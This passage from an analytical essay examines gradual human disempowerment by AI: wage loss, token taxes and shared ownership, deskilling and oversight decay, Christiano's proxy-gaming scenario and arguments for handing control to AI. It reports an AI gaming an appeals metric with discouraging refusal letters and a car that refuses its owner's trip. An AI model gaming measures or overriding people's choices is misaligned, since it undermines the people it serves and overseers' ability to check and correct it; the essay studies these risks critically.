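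Matthew Barnett, who later cofounded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, drew the opposite lesson from the aristocracy's decline. In a comment of 30 January 2025 on the paper's announcement, he argued that a peaceful, lawful decline in humanity's relative power could be acceptable. He said that few people today regret the aristocrats' loss of influence, that individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and that most other people gained. In his view, people could similarly trade with AI systems that had different goals, to the benefit of both. He added that the interests of AI systems may also matter morally.

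A sceptic asked Barnett what people would have to trade once machines did everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property. Retired people already live on savings, investments and public benefits, and the law protects each of us from the rest of society, which could easily overpower any one person. The sceptic then asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a law to keep humans out of their forests.

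Barnett is right that weak people can live safely among stronger ones, but they are safer when the strong need the same laws. The industrialists who overtook the aristocracy wanted secure property as much as the aristocrats did. Future owners of AI companies would probably want it too, which should help anyone who holds similar shares. This shared interest does not protect households living on state payments, because the owners don't need the laws that tax them to fund those payments. Even if Barnett is right that relative decline can be harmless, people who depend on such payments could do little to stop it from becoming absolute.

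Davidson thinks the rich could keep everyone now living alive very cheaply, even if each person had up to eight children. One reply was that a government or a billionaire might still prefer to use the resources for something else, such as a new race of AI systems modelled on the best of humanity.

### How much a vote is worth without a wage

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a form of company for AI agents. One objection is that these companies would accumulate resources. The paper responds partly that they could be taxed, and that taxes might distort AI's behaviour less than people's, since people can respond by taking more leisure. For other kinds of disempowerment, the paper relies on politics, arguing that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI.

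Pensioners are good evidence for this view. Few of them work, yet in most rich democracies they receive large public payments that politicians are afraid to cut. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise very pessimistic, doubts that the link between paying taxes and having representation is crucial. He cites Mitt Romney's 2012 remark about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax, and those Americans could still vote. But the workers who fund pensions expect to receive them later, and many have parents who rely on a pension now. If almost everyone lived on public payments, the people funding those payments would not have these reasons to be generous.

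Duvenaud expects elections to continue but to decide less. He told Wiblin that politicians will promise to keep people in charge, then find that competition with other countries limits what they can do. Meanwhile, millions of people without jobs would have time to protest. Today a government can tolerate some road-blocking because most people have to be at work, and it has to let them move freely to get there. Duvenaud thinks a state that faced full-time protesters and didn't need their work would restrict their freedom. Wiblin noted the tension in people losing political power because they had become so good at making trouble, and Duvenaud agreed that he meant this.

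He also worries that citizens would turn against each other. People who earn their own living can succeed without making others worse off, but when they all share a fixed sum from the state, each group's gain is another's loss, and each has a reason to argue that the others deserve less. He compares them to "baby birds cheeping" for food, though he grants that they might instead unite to demand a larger total.

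### Why losses in one area could spread

Voters might use the state to protect their incomes, or rely on public opinion to protect the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these defences depend on one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on changing both laws and public attitudes.

In the worked example, cutting the tax on capital from 50% to 40% would save the owners 95 units a year. If they spent 1% of their after-tax income on a successful campaign for the cut, the first year's saving would be twenty times what they spent. Working households would lose the same 95 units, and with a combined income of 525 they could outspend the owners. The owners would still have an advantage, though not a certain win, because the households would find it hard to organise. Each of the millions of households would lose only a little and might hope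 that others would pay for the opposing campaign.

A coauthor of the paper complained that Davidson had looked at the economy in isolation. They worried less about people going without a basic income than about the spread of the idea that it is good to hand over as much power to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson asked in reply why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't reinforce one another in a good direction, since they start out in fairly good shape. He thought that if people kept their wealth, they could use it to keep their influence over culture and government. But he agreed that ordinary economic competition would push culture towards handing over power to AI, even if people stayed rich.

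Kulveit also thinks Davidson relies too much on consumers. Culture shapes people's preferences, which economists usually take as given, so whoever produces most of the culture influences what consumers want. His example is political discussion on Twitter, where people in India and Pakistan earn a modest income running anonymous accounts that affect how Americans as rich as Elon Musk think. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. Human ownership may not help if the owners are companies competing for clicks.

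Feedback of this kind can turn a small loss into a large one and make it harder to reverse, but something else has to set the initial direction. In the replacement account, the fall in the value of people's work does this. The coauthor's worry suggests that a change in what people believe could do it too.

### Taxing tokens or sharing out the shares

Irwin, Wu and Barez want governments to act before they lose the incentive to care about their citizens. They propose a *token tax*, a surcharge on the use of AI models. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly bill by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. Under a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

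They argue that the tax would preserve public revenue as wage taxes bring in less. Because governments would collect it where the customer is, countries without AI companies would also benefit, and companies couldn't avoid it by moving their data centres to a tax haven. To protect investment, it would apply only to sales to final consumers by AI companies above a certain size.

The tax would be difficult to collect, because a company could under-report its tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that cloud providers check the counts from outside and, if that fails, charge a standard rate for each type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. The researchers acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved research problems, and that a company running its own copy of a free model could avoid the tax altogether. The United States might also retaliate, as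 it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services.

Even a perfectly enforced token tax would protect the government's income better than its citizens' influence. Because business use is exempt, an insurer could replace its claims staff without paying the tax. A government that lived on token taxes would also depend on AI revenue, a situation Irwin, Wu and Barez compare to an oil state. The tax gives the government only a weak reason to want consumers to have money. If the government paid a household $100 and the household spent it all on AI services, a 10% tax would return about $9.

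The idea has nevertheless moved quickly into American politics. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported in June that progressives were proposing taxes on tokens and on data centres' energy before the midterm elections. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a token tax among options ranging from water fees to public ownership, and gives checking power as one purpose of such taxes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described a bill in September that would spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. Funding these jobs comes closer to restoring people's leverage, because parents would soon notice a strike by childcare workers.

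Another approach is to give people capital instead of an income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a tax on capital that funds a basic income can produce the same distribution of income as spreading ownership. But to keep the distribution the same, the payments have to rise with capital income, and owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases. Suppose the economy in the example doubles again to 2,000 while wages stay at 50 and the payments at 475. Working households' share of all income falls from 52.5% to 26%, although neither their wages nor their payments have fallen. If they had owned half the capital instead, they would receive 975 from it.

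Davidson suggests taxing AI to give everyone money that they must invest, with a law that lets them spend only the returns. The state would then not have to redistribute income every year. Kulveit doubts that ordinary investors could keep up with such a fast-changing economy, and another defender of the paper noted in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would instead give the federal government a 50% share in leading AI companies (Bramwell, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*), though households would still depend on what the government did with that share.

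Private shares would be safer than payments, but they also depend on the state, because courts have to enforce ownership. Kulveit thinks the state therefore becomes more important once wages are gone. Davidson objected that property already depends entirely on the state. The reply was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Citizens' best protection might be to own the same kind of shares as the rich, so that a government couldn't take them without alarming every other investor. Davidson's rule against spending the capital would weaken that protection, since it would probably require special accounts that a later government could single out.

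## How people can lose agency while keeping their jobs

Taxes and shares could help people who have lost their wages. The forty caseworkers in the rubber-stamp office still have theirs, so those remedies would do nothing for them. The dependence account explains what they have lost in five steps:

1. Delegating a decision to AI saves effort, so people do it more and more.
2. They get less practice, and their skills fade or never develop.
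3. They become worse at checking what the AI does.
4. Doing without AI becomes very costly.
5. They still have the formal authority to decide, but they no longer use it.

The process can stop at any step. Most people who rely on calculators have reached the second step. They would struggle with long division, but they would still notice if a restaurant bill for two came to $9,000.

### Convenience and competition

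People will start delegating work to AI if it saves them real effort and the harm comes later or falls on somebody else. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on an AI's recommendation saves half an hour today but becomes very slightly worse at assessing claims, which will mostly hurt future claimants. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term *enfeeblement* for the gradual loss of ability that results from many small delegations, each of which seems rational in isolation.

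In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger used the term "enfeeblement" for people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of AI. They feared that enfeebled people and institutions would mismanage the dangerous technologies they had inherited. They proposed regularly measuring abilities such as numeracy, literacy and attention span, so that societies would notice a decline. Krueger later cowrote the paper that introduced the term "gradual disempowerment".

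Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has given several versions of the argument. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he suggested that AI could make the world so complex and fast-moving that people have to outsource important decisions to keep up. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, describes a "gradual slide into dependence" in which people hand over tasks for convenience. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put more weight on competitive pressure, as Mowshowitz did in his reply to Cowen.

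The measures that could prevent the first step depend on which motive is stronger. If caseworkers delegate for convenience, the ministry could make them record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A trading firm that imposed the same rule might go bankrupt unless its competitors had to follow it too. Dependence may be easier to prevent in benefits offices than in a market because they have no competitors, although they do face budget pressure.

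The enfeeblement argument, however, does not show that people who keep their jobs would also become enfeebled. In the 2023 overview, people have little reason to learn anything because AI has already taken most of their jobs, and the 2025 version also begins with workers losing theirs. The dependence account still needs to explain how someone can lose a skill while holding a job that requires it.

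### How much practice does a skill need?

A person loses a skill only if she delegates the work that exercised it and nothing else takes its place. A caseworker who lets software add up an applicant's income loses some skill at arithmetic, but if she lets it decide whether the medical evidence is convincing, she loses the main skill of her job.

Recruits may never learn to assess claims themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which employers and workers stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over. A student who believes that AI will assess all claims by the time she graduates has little reason to learn how. Skills could therefore decline before anyone delegates work to AI, and even if the AI turns out worse than people expected.

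Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned the second step into a mathematical model. They let H be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and D the share of tasks she delegates. Her skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which depends on how fast people learn (α), how much they practise (1 − D) and how much skill they already have, because it is easier to improve at something you can partly do. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets a complete beginner start learning. The second term represents forgetting, at a speed β. In another equation, delegation grows whenever the AI is more capable than the person, and grows faster if everyone else is delegating too.

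Suppose people learn ten times as fast as they forget, and delegate a fixed share of their work. Solving the first equation for the level at which skill settles gives:

| Share of work delegated | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 95% | 1% |

In this example, people can delegate half their work and lose very little. Most of the damage comes from delegating the last few cases, so the second step is relatively easy to prevent. In Park and colleagues' own simulations, people who had to do 20% of their tasks without AI kept 92% more skill than people without that rule. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

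In the model, people also lost more skill as AI improved. Simulated people kept more than 80% of their skill when the AI's ability was below 80% of an expert's, but only 16% when it reached 90%. The steepest drop came at about 85%, a level GPT-4 had passed in March 2023, according to the researchers' average of four exam and coding benchmarks.

Park and colleagues' model is a poor guide to what has happened in real offices. An AI system can pass a bar exam and still be unable to run a law practice, and many employers don't let staff delegate whenever they like. The speed of forgetting, β, was also estimated from a single observation in each of four fields, and some value of β would fit that observation whether or not the model was right. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) argues that delegation and declining ability reinforce each other, but concedes that there is no direct long-term evidence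 yet of AI-driven cognitive decline. Shorter experiments have, however, found that people do worse after losing access to AI.

### When a better AI lets more mistakes through

Suppose the AI in the benefits office recommends 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. A practised caseworker catches 80% of the mistakes, so 10 reach the public. A new version makes only 20 mistakes, but by then the caseworker is out of practice and catches only 25% of them, so 15 reach the public.

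| | AI's mistakes | Caught | Reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI, practised reviewer | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| New AI, practised reviewer | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| New AI, unpractised reviewer | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| New AI, no reviewer | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The AI makes 60% fewer mistakes, but 50% more mistakes reach the public. The ministry might not notice this if it judges the AI by how often staff overrule it. If staff overrule only real mistakes, they now overrule it 5 times instead of 40, and the ministry may conclude that the AI is eight times as good. It is only two and a half times as good, and the rest of the apparent improvement comes from staff catching a smaller share of its mistakes.

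The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the unpractised caseworker still caught 60% of the mistakes, only 8 would get through and the new arrangement would be better than the old one. So the third step requires people's ability to catch mistakes to decline faster than the AI's mistakes do.

People may become worse at catching an AI's mistakes as the AI improves. Someone who finds 5 mistakes in 1,000 files expects the next file to be fine, and the mistakes that a better AI still makes may be harder to spot. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983): designers automate a task because people are unreliable at it, then leave those people to take over when the machine fails, which requires more skill than the original job.

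As a partial remedy, airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a fake weapon into the image of a passenger's bag to test whether the screener notices. A ministry could plant mistakes in the same way, which would keep caseworkers alert and measure how many they catch. Park and colleagues' simulations also suggest this could help, since occasional AI failures raised people's skill 2.7-fold.

### Christiano's problem with measurement

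A caseworker may keep all her skill and still be unable to check an AI that has become too good at producing whatever the ministry measures. Christiano describes this danger in the first half of *What failure looks like* and calls it a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

Christiano notes that trial and error works well for goals people can easily measure over short periods. An AI can learn to persuade a voter by trying many messages and keeping those that work. Helping the voter work out whom to support is much harder to learn this way, because nobody can quickly score the result. Machine learning therefore widens the gap between what people can measure and what they want. Police forces, for example, might use it to reduce reported crimes without preventing many crimes.

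The benefits office might measure fairness by counting appeals. An AI that learns to minimise appeals could make better decisions, or it could write refusal letters so discouraging that rejected claimants give up. At first somebody would notice and choose a better measure. Christiano expects such fixes to work until the systems become too complicated for people to correct unaided. People would then need AI to design the fixes, and that AI would also be optimising for something easy to measure.

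In Christiano's version, people fall behind because machine reasoning improves, even if their own doesn't get worse. Compulsory practice would do little about that. Giving caseworkers information that the AI doesn't control would help more. For instance, they could visit a random sample of rejected claimants. Christiano assumes that engineers have failed to make AI do what people intend, so his argument is weaker if they succeed.

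### Why stopping becomes expensive

With the AI, each caseworker might clear forty files a day, compared with four by hand. If the system failed for a week, the office would fall 7,200 files behind even if all forty caseworkers were as skilled as ever. The fourth step therefore doesn't depend entirely on the second and third, because it also happens when an organisation takes on more work than it could handle without AI.

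Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that once businesses and infrastructure depend on AI, shutting it off will do enormous damage, as shutting off a power grid would. But people depend on power grids without losing control over their governments, and engineers can shut down part of a grid for repairs. A system that is so damaging to shut off becomes dangerous when people also have no other way to correct it.

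Park and colleagues go further and claim that once skill has almost vanished, even removing the AI wouldn't restore it on any practical timescale. Their equation doesn't support this. They estimate that recovery would take roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α, but that assumes people keep learning as slowly as complete beginners. In the model, learning speeds up as skill returns. With no delegation, a person starting from zero regains half of full skill in about 4.6/α, less than a twentieth of their estimate. People in the model stay unskilled because they keep delegating, which they do because the AI is still better than they are.

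The fourth step therefore depends partly on what people want. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) uses the term *preference inversion* for the extreme case, in which a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task well enough alone, and discounts or denies the loss. Someone in this state wouldn't ask for training.

Institutions sometimes pay to keep a skill they rarely use. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. The Academy was preparing for a specific threat and still had people who could teach the subject. A ministry that has never had a serious outage may see no reason to spend money on preserving its staff's skills until an outage happens.

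### Authority that nobody uses

By the fifth step, the law still allows caseworkers to overrule the AI, but none of them has both a reason and the ability to do so. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls people in this position a *moral crumple zone*, a term it borrows from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. They are there to absorb the blame for outcomes they don't control. The caseworker's signature is on the refusal letter, so the claimant's lawyer will want to question her.

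*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen to whole governments. AI systems that select information for officials would favour vivid crises over slow problems. Governments would then keep moving analysts from long-term work to emergencies, and the best analysts would leave. Human deliberation would look slow and expensive beside AI, so governments would use less of it. Eventually they would have nobody who could contest the AI's decisions, although people would still vote and legislators would still pass budgets.

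In Sahoo's simulations, governments pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. If people can contest decisions and rules reserve some attention for important but less visible problems, governments still pass it within 25 to 35 years. These figures depend on Sahoo's assumptions about institutions after AGI and shouldn't be read as forecasts. A right of appeal does little good if no one has the expertise to hear the appeal, so Sahoo wants constitutions to protect the budgets of agencies that work on long-term problems, and to require human deliberation on major decisions even when AI would be faster.

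In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) compares the end of the process to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers incapable. His best-known example is the singer Britney Spears. A court put her father in charge of her affairs in 2008, and the arrangement lasted until 2021. For much of that time she kept recording and performing, including a four-year run of shows in Las Vegas, while other people controlled her money and many of her personal decisions.

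A court imposed that arrangement on Spears, whereas people choose to delegate to AI. Krook answers that institutions will resist human decisions once machines make better ones. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover doctors who overrule the AI, or a ministry might discipline caseworkers who do it too often. Delegating would then no longer be a free choice. This is plausible but not inevitable, because the same institutions could make disagreement easier. The ministry could ask caseworkers to give a short reason both when they approve a recommendation and when they overrule it.

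### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that feedback in these scenarios always makes things worse, whereas people throughout history have organised against technologies, regulated them and changed how they used them. He expects similar responses to AI, including major social conflict. He also mentions *reactance*, the tendency of people to push back when they feel that something threatens their freedom.

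The objection seems stronger against the replacement account. When the ministry closes an office, forty people lose their jobs on a particular day and know whom to blame. In the rubber-stamp office, nobody has an obvious occasion to protest, and the staff may like the easier work.

Claimants might protest instead. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money back from benefit recipients using a crude automated calculation that averaged their annual income, mostly without a human check. Recipients, lawyers and journalists fought it, and in a 2019 court case the government conceded that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The resistance took about three years to succeed, even though many of the victims knew they didn't owe the money. If an AI wrongly refuses people a benefit under complicated medical rules, they may not realise it has made a mistake.

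### Friends, culture and lawmaking

Kulveit and colleagues describe much of this process too. They expect AI companions to offer more patience and affection than most people can find elsewhere, and AI intermediaries to choose and interpret much of what people read and watch. As more of social life passes through AI, avoiding it would become a disadvantage. They compare this to the legal system, which most people can't handle without a lawyer.

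Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens would find the results harder to understand or criticise, and an oversight board might need another AI to review the first. Everyone would keep their positions and elections would continue, but parliament would be rubber-stamping the AI's decisions.

People can give up civic participation for convenience even without AI. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), the political scientist Theda Skocpol traced how professionally run advocacy groups replaced American associations with local chapters. Members who had once run meetings and elected officers now mostly sent money. They could still influence policy through the professionals they funded, but they had fewer chances to learn to organise things themselves. An AI that drafts a citizen's letter to her representative and summarises the reply could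 reduce participation further.

Some of these changes fit both accounts. If a man confides in an AI companion instead of his friends, the companion replaces them, and they lose the influence they had because he needed them. He also becomes dependent on the companion and may lose the habit of dealing with people who disagree with him.

Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with Indigenous cultures in North America fits only the replacement account. Indigenous artists are producing remarkable work with modern tools and reaching wider audiences, yet their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. Human culture could end up in the same position. People would still be skilled and active, but most of what shaped society would no longer come from them, and more practice wouldn't change that.

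### What if the AI is nearly always right?

If the next version of the AI made only 5 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, all 5 would reach the public without review, but that is still fewer than the 10 that got past a practised caseworker with the original system. Insisting on human judgement could then mean wrongly refusing money to disabled people so that officials stay in practice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) accepts that delegation can be harmless when the AI is reliable and people rarely need the skill it displaces.

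This objection is right if only accuracy matters, but someone still has to check that the AI is accurate. Auditors who catch only a quarter of its mistakes would report an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 when the true rate was 5 in 1,000, and they might not notice if the AI later got worse. The ministry would need to keep a few caseworkers expert, perhaps four of the forty. This would protect claimants from bad decisions, but the other thirty-six caseworkers would still lose their agency.

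Accuracy also requires a right answer. Whether the law should treat an illness that comes and goes as a disability depends on what a society owes its members, and even a perfectly reliable AI would only apply the answer it was given. People who have never assessed a claim can still have opinions on this, but they may not know which cases the present rule treats badly, because that knowledge used to come from the caseworkers.

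Krook's argument holds even if the AI makes no mistakes. He imagines an AGI that acts in humanity's best interests and says that people would still lose something for which "no reward can adequately compensate". He takes seriously the reply that delegation can be good, and cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. But he also imagines a car that prioritizes safety so heavily that it refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night.

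The overprotective car is the more worrying case because its owner cannot decide where to go, while a passenger who merely lets a car do the driving still can. Krook's first assumption, that nothing could make up for a loss of autonomy, is too strong to distinguish these cases. People willingly give up some control to surgeons and pilots, and most would think it foolish not to. His argument is more convincing when it concerns losing control over one's goals, or losing the ability to take back what one has delegated.

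How much people should mind losing agency in jobs they keep depends on what kind of life is worth having. The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026) is the founding document of a council on AI ethics that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, announced in February. Brian Boyd, its main author, considers job loss, bias and safety vital concerns but thinks people first need to ask who they are and who they hope to become. Two caseworkers could agree on every fact about the AI and still disagree about how much the loss matters, if one was glad to be rid of the paperwork and the other felt that her work had lost its point.

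Very capable AI might also reverse the process. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that halfway scenarios are unstable because people with fairly well-aligned AI will use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, while people who have lost the power to do that will lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the period he had described might be brief. A slow decline requires AI that is good enough to depend on for many years but doesn't help people recover. An AI tutor could probably retrain the forty caseworkers, but only if someone in the ministry wanted that.

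## When handing over a decision is a loss of agency

People handed over decisions long before they had AI. Patients take the pills their doctors prescribe, tourists follow maps, and home buyers let lawyers read the contract. The dependence account needs a test that separates harmful delegation from useful help, because without one it would imply that most of modern life is a loss of agency.

### What counts as disempowerment

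*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, provides the most precise test so far in its definition of situational disempowerment. The three parts of the definition are inaccurate beliefs, inauthentic value judgements, and actions that conflict with a person's values, including actions that others take on that person's behalf.

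The paper's example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a local forest. In one version, an AI assistant leads her to believe the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. In another, she knows the facts, but the conversation pressures her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. In the third, she knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but she is short of time and asks the AI to write her public comment, which misstates her position. An AI that talked a supporter of the project into opposing it would disempower that person just as much.

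By this definition, losing a skill is harmful only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on that judgement. Deference isn't harmful in itself. Children rightly defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which someone else is in charge. But Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substituted its own values for theirs would risk disempowering them, however good its intentions.

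The definition covers what happens to a person, not what she is able to do, so it includes the harm dependence causes but not dependence itself. The woman with the misleading comment counts as situationally disempowered even though she could have written an accurate one. A caseworker who can no longer assess a claim doesn't count, as long as the AI makes decisions she would have agreed with. On the dependence account, she has still lost agency, because she couldn't change course if the decisions got worse.

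It is also hard to apply, because you can rarely tell from a conversation what someone values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which was severe in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They also looked for signs of regret, such as users saying "it wasn't me" after sending messages the AI had written for them.

### Reversing, understanding and contesting

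Another test is whether a person could take back the power to decide without more hardship than she could bear. The test has to apply to the whole arrangement rather than to a single decision, since a patient can choose a different surgeon next time even though nobody can reverse her appendix operation. It explains what is wrong with a guardianship that the person under it can't end, but it misses some harms. If a woman asks a chatbot how to answer every message from her husband, her marriage may already be suffering even though she could stop at any time.

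A stricter test would require her to understand the decision. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) criticizes the opposite view, which he calls *AI preemptionism*. On this view, if an AI is reliably better than you at some subject, its verdict should replace your own reasons, not just add to them, because a compromise between a better judge and a worse one usually lowers accuracy. Lange objects that the AI may have missed something you know, and that its record of success makes it tempting to assume it hasn't. If it can't explain its verdict, you also give up your own reasons and get none in return.

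He proposes that people defer to a proven AI by default, but hold back in four situations:

- The question falls outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making mistakes.
- A comparably reliable expert or AI disagrees.
- The user has information that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

This requires far less of people than doing the AI's job would. A patient who can't read a scan may still know that she had the same symptoms last year and that they went away. Lange also hopes that watching for these situations will keep experts in practice. That is doubtful, because if the situations rarely arise, a physician will defer nearly all the time, and extensive delegation destroyed skill in Park and colleagues' model.

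The remaining test is whether somebody can contest the decision and get it changed. Unlike the test of understanding, it works for large groups. Few voters know how a central bank sets interest rates, but their representatives can question its governor and rewrite its mandate. But as *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out, a person who keeps the final choice over whether to use an AI's output doesn't necessarily control the action that follows. The caseworkers in the rubber-stamp office, for example, have the final choice on every file. A claimant has a real power to contest a decision only if her appeal reaches someone who can decide differently.

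### Navigating by satellite

Sharma and colleagues use navigation as their example of harmless deskilling. A sailor who switches from the stars to GPS loses a skill, but she still chooses her destination and knows her position more accurately than before. She doesn't need to know how the satellites work, as long as she doubts obviously wrong readings, such as one that places her ship on land.

Relying on GPS is more worrying when judged by how easily it can be reversed, and that depends on who relies on it. A driver whose phone dies can stop and ask for directions, but a navy whose enemy jams GPS can't, which is partly why the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation.

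All these tests can also miss people who never delegated anything. In 2018, the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed dozens of streets to non-residents at rush hour because navigation apps were sending commuters through them. Each driver had chosen her own destination and got there sooner, but together the drivers had let a few companies decide how much traffic the residents would live with. The residents could contest that only through local politics, and a court struck down the town's restrictions later that year.

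### Trusting a doctor, and trusting a better AI

Sharma and colleagues say that every medical consultation has the potential to disempower the patient, because the doctor controls access to prescription drugs and shapes what he believes about his own body. The consultation actually disempowers him only when she fails to act in what he considers his best interest. Medical training and ethics exist partly to make such failures unlikely, and an unhappy patient can seek a second opinion or complain to a regulator.

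*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes patients' trust in clinicians as legitimate because training and experience put clinicians in a better position to judge, but warns that a chatbot's reliability may vary. That is a good reason for caution about an untested chatbot, but a much weaker reason for caution about a system that has outperformed doctors.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced such a system in October. It simulates a panel of clinical experts, who decide step by step what to ask the patient and which tests to order. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians. The physicians could use textbooks and the internet on these cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).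 On more typical emergency cases, the system was correct 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

These results make it possible to put numbers on the argument for preemptionism. Suppose that whether the AI gets a hard case right has no bearing on whether a physician does. Out of 100 cases, the results would be:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 30 | 53 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 11 |

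A physician who always followed the AI would be right in 83 cases. By overruling it, she could get at most 6 more right, but in 53 cases she could replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. If she correctly overruled the AI in 3 of the 6 and wrongly overruled it in 3 of the 53, her patients would be no better off than if she had always followed it. Lange's four situations are useful only if they help her distinguish the 6 cases from the 53.

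The comparison is somewhat unfair to physicians, because those on the hard cases were generalists and a hospital would normally send such patients to specialists. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that they did not establish what would happen to patients. Under Lange's first condition, a physician in a real clinic still has grounds not to hand over the decision. Those grounds will weaken if hospital trials go well, and Microsoft is planning one in Boston.

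A correct diagnosis increases the patient's agency. He was never going to diagnose himself, and he will now make his choices with more accurate beliefs. Some AI diagnoses would improve the physician's understanding too. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) opens with a patient who gets worse after treatment for a blood clot in the lungs. The medical team suspects that the medicine isn't working, but an AI that has read the patient's records correctly suggests lupus, which can inflame the heart. A physician can check a suggestion like that and remember it next time.

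The patient's position gets worse if every hospital buys the same system, because he will learn nothing new from a second opinion and so lose the easiest way to contest the first. It also gets worse if the system recommends treatments, because the right choice may depend on his preferences as well as on medical facts. Someone with advanced cancer might prefer four good months to ten bad ones. An AI's record of accurate diagnoses doesn't show that it can predict which he would choose, and a physician used to approving its output may not think to ask him.

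### Could it be a mistake to refuse?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people should want to delegate much more than this. He says people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better in every respect. He cares whether decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, not who makes them. Refusing to hand over control to such an AI "could be a grave mistake", which he compares to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If citizens found it hard to oversee a government run by AI, each could have an AI that represented her political interests.

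A similar argument caused a public row in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters point to self-driving cars. They say that once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all, and that refusing similar help with disease or disasters would be irrational or even unethical.

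In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency and called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This distinction works well for cars but is harder to apply in a benefits office, where the AI completes one file at a time and its decisions together determine who gets public money.

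Handing over control may have many supporters among people who work on AI. The writer Ruxandra Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community is in favour (cited in Williams (2026), *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*). She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published the estimate, so it is at best a rough impression. Some of this support is closer to resignation. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a large AI company says that rule by a benevolent AI is better than everyone dying, but isn't the outcome he prefers. According to The Harvard Crimson's article *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, who is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that people in the industry accept the idea because they think it is inevitable, not because they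 think it is good.

Kulveit's question about whose interests a government's AI would serve applies here too. Another of Davidson's critics asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today when better ones are available. Recognising good advice takes some of the same wisdom as giving it, so people with poor judgement might pick a flattering AI over a truthful one. Davidson replied that an AI adviser was more likely to let people drift into a disappointing future than to let them all die without warning.

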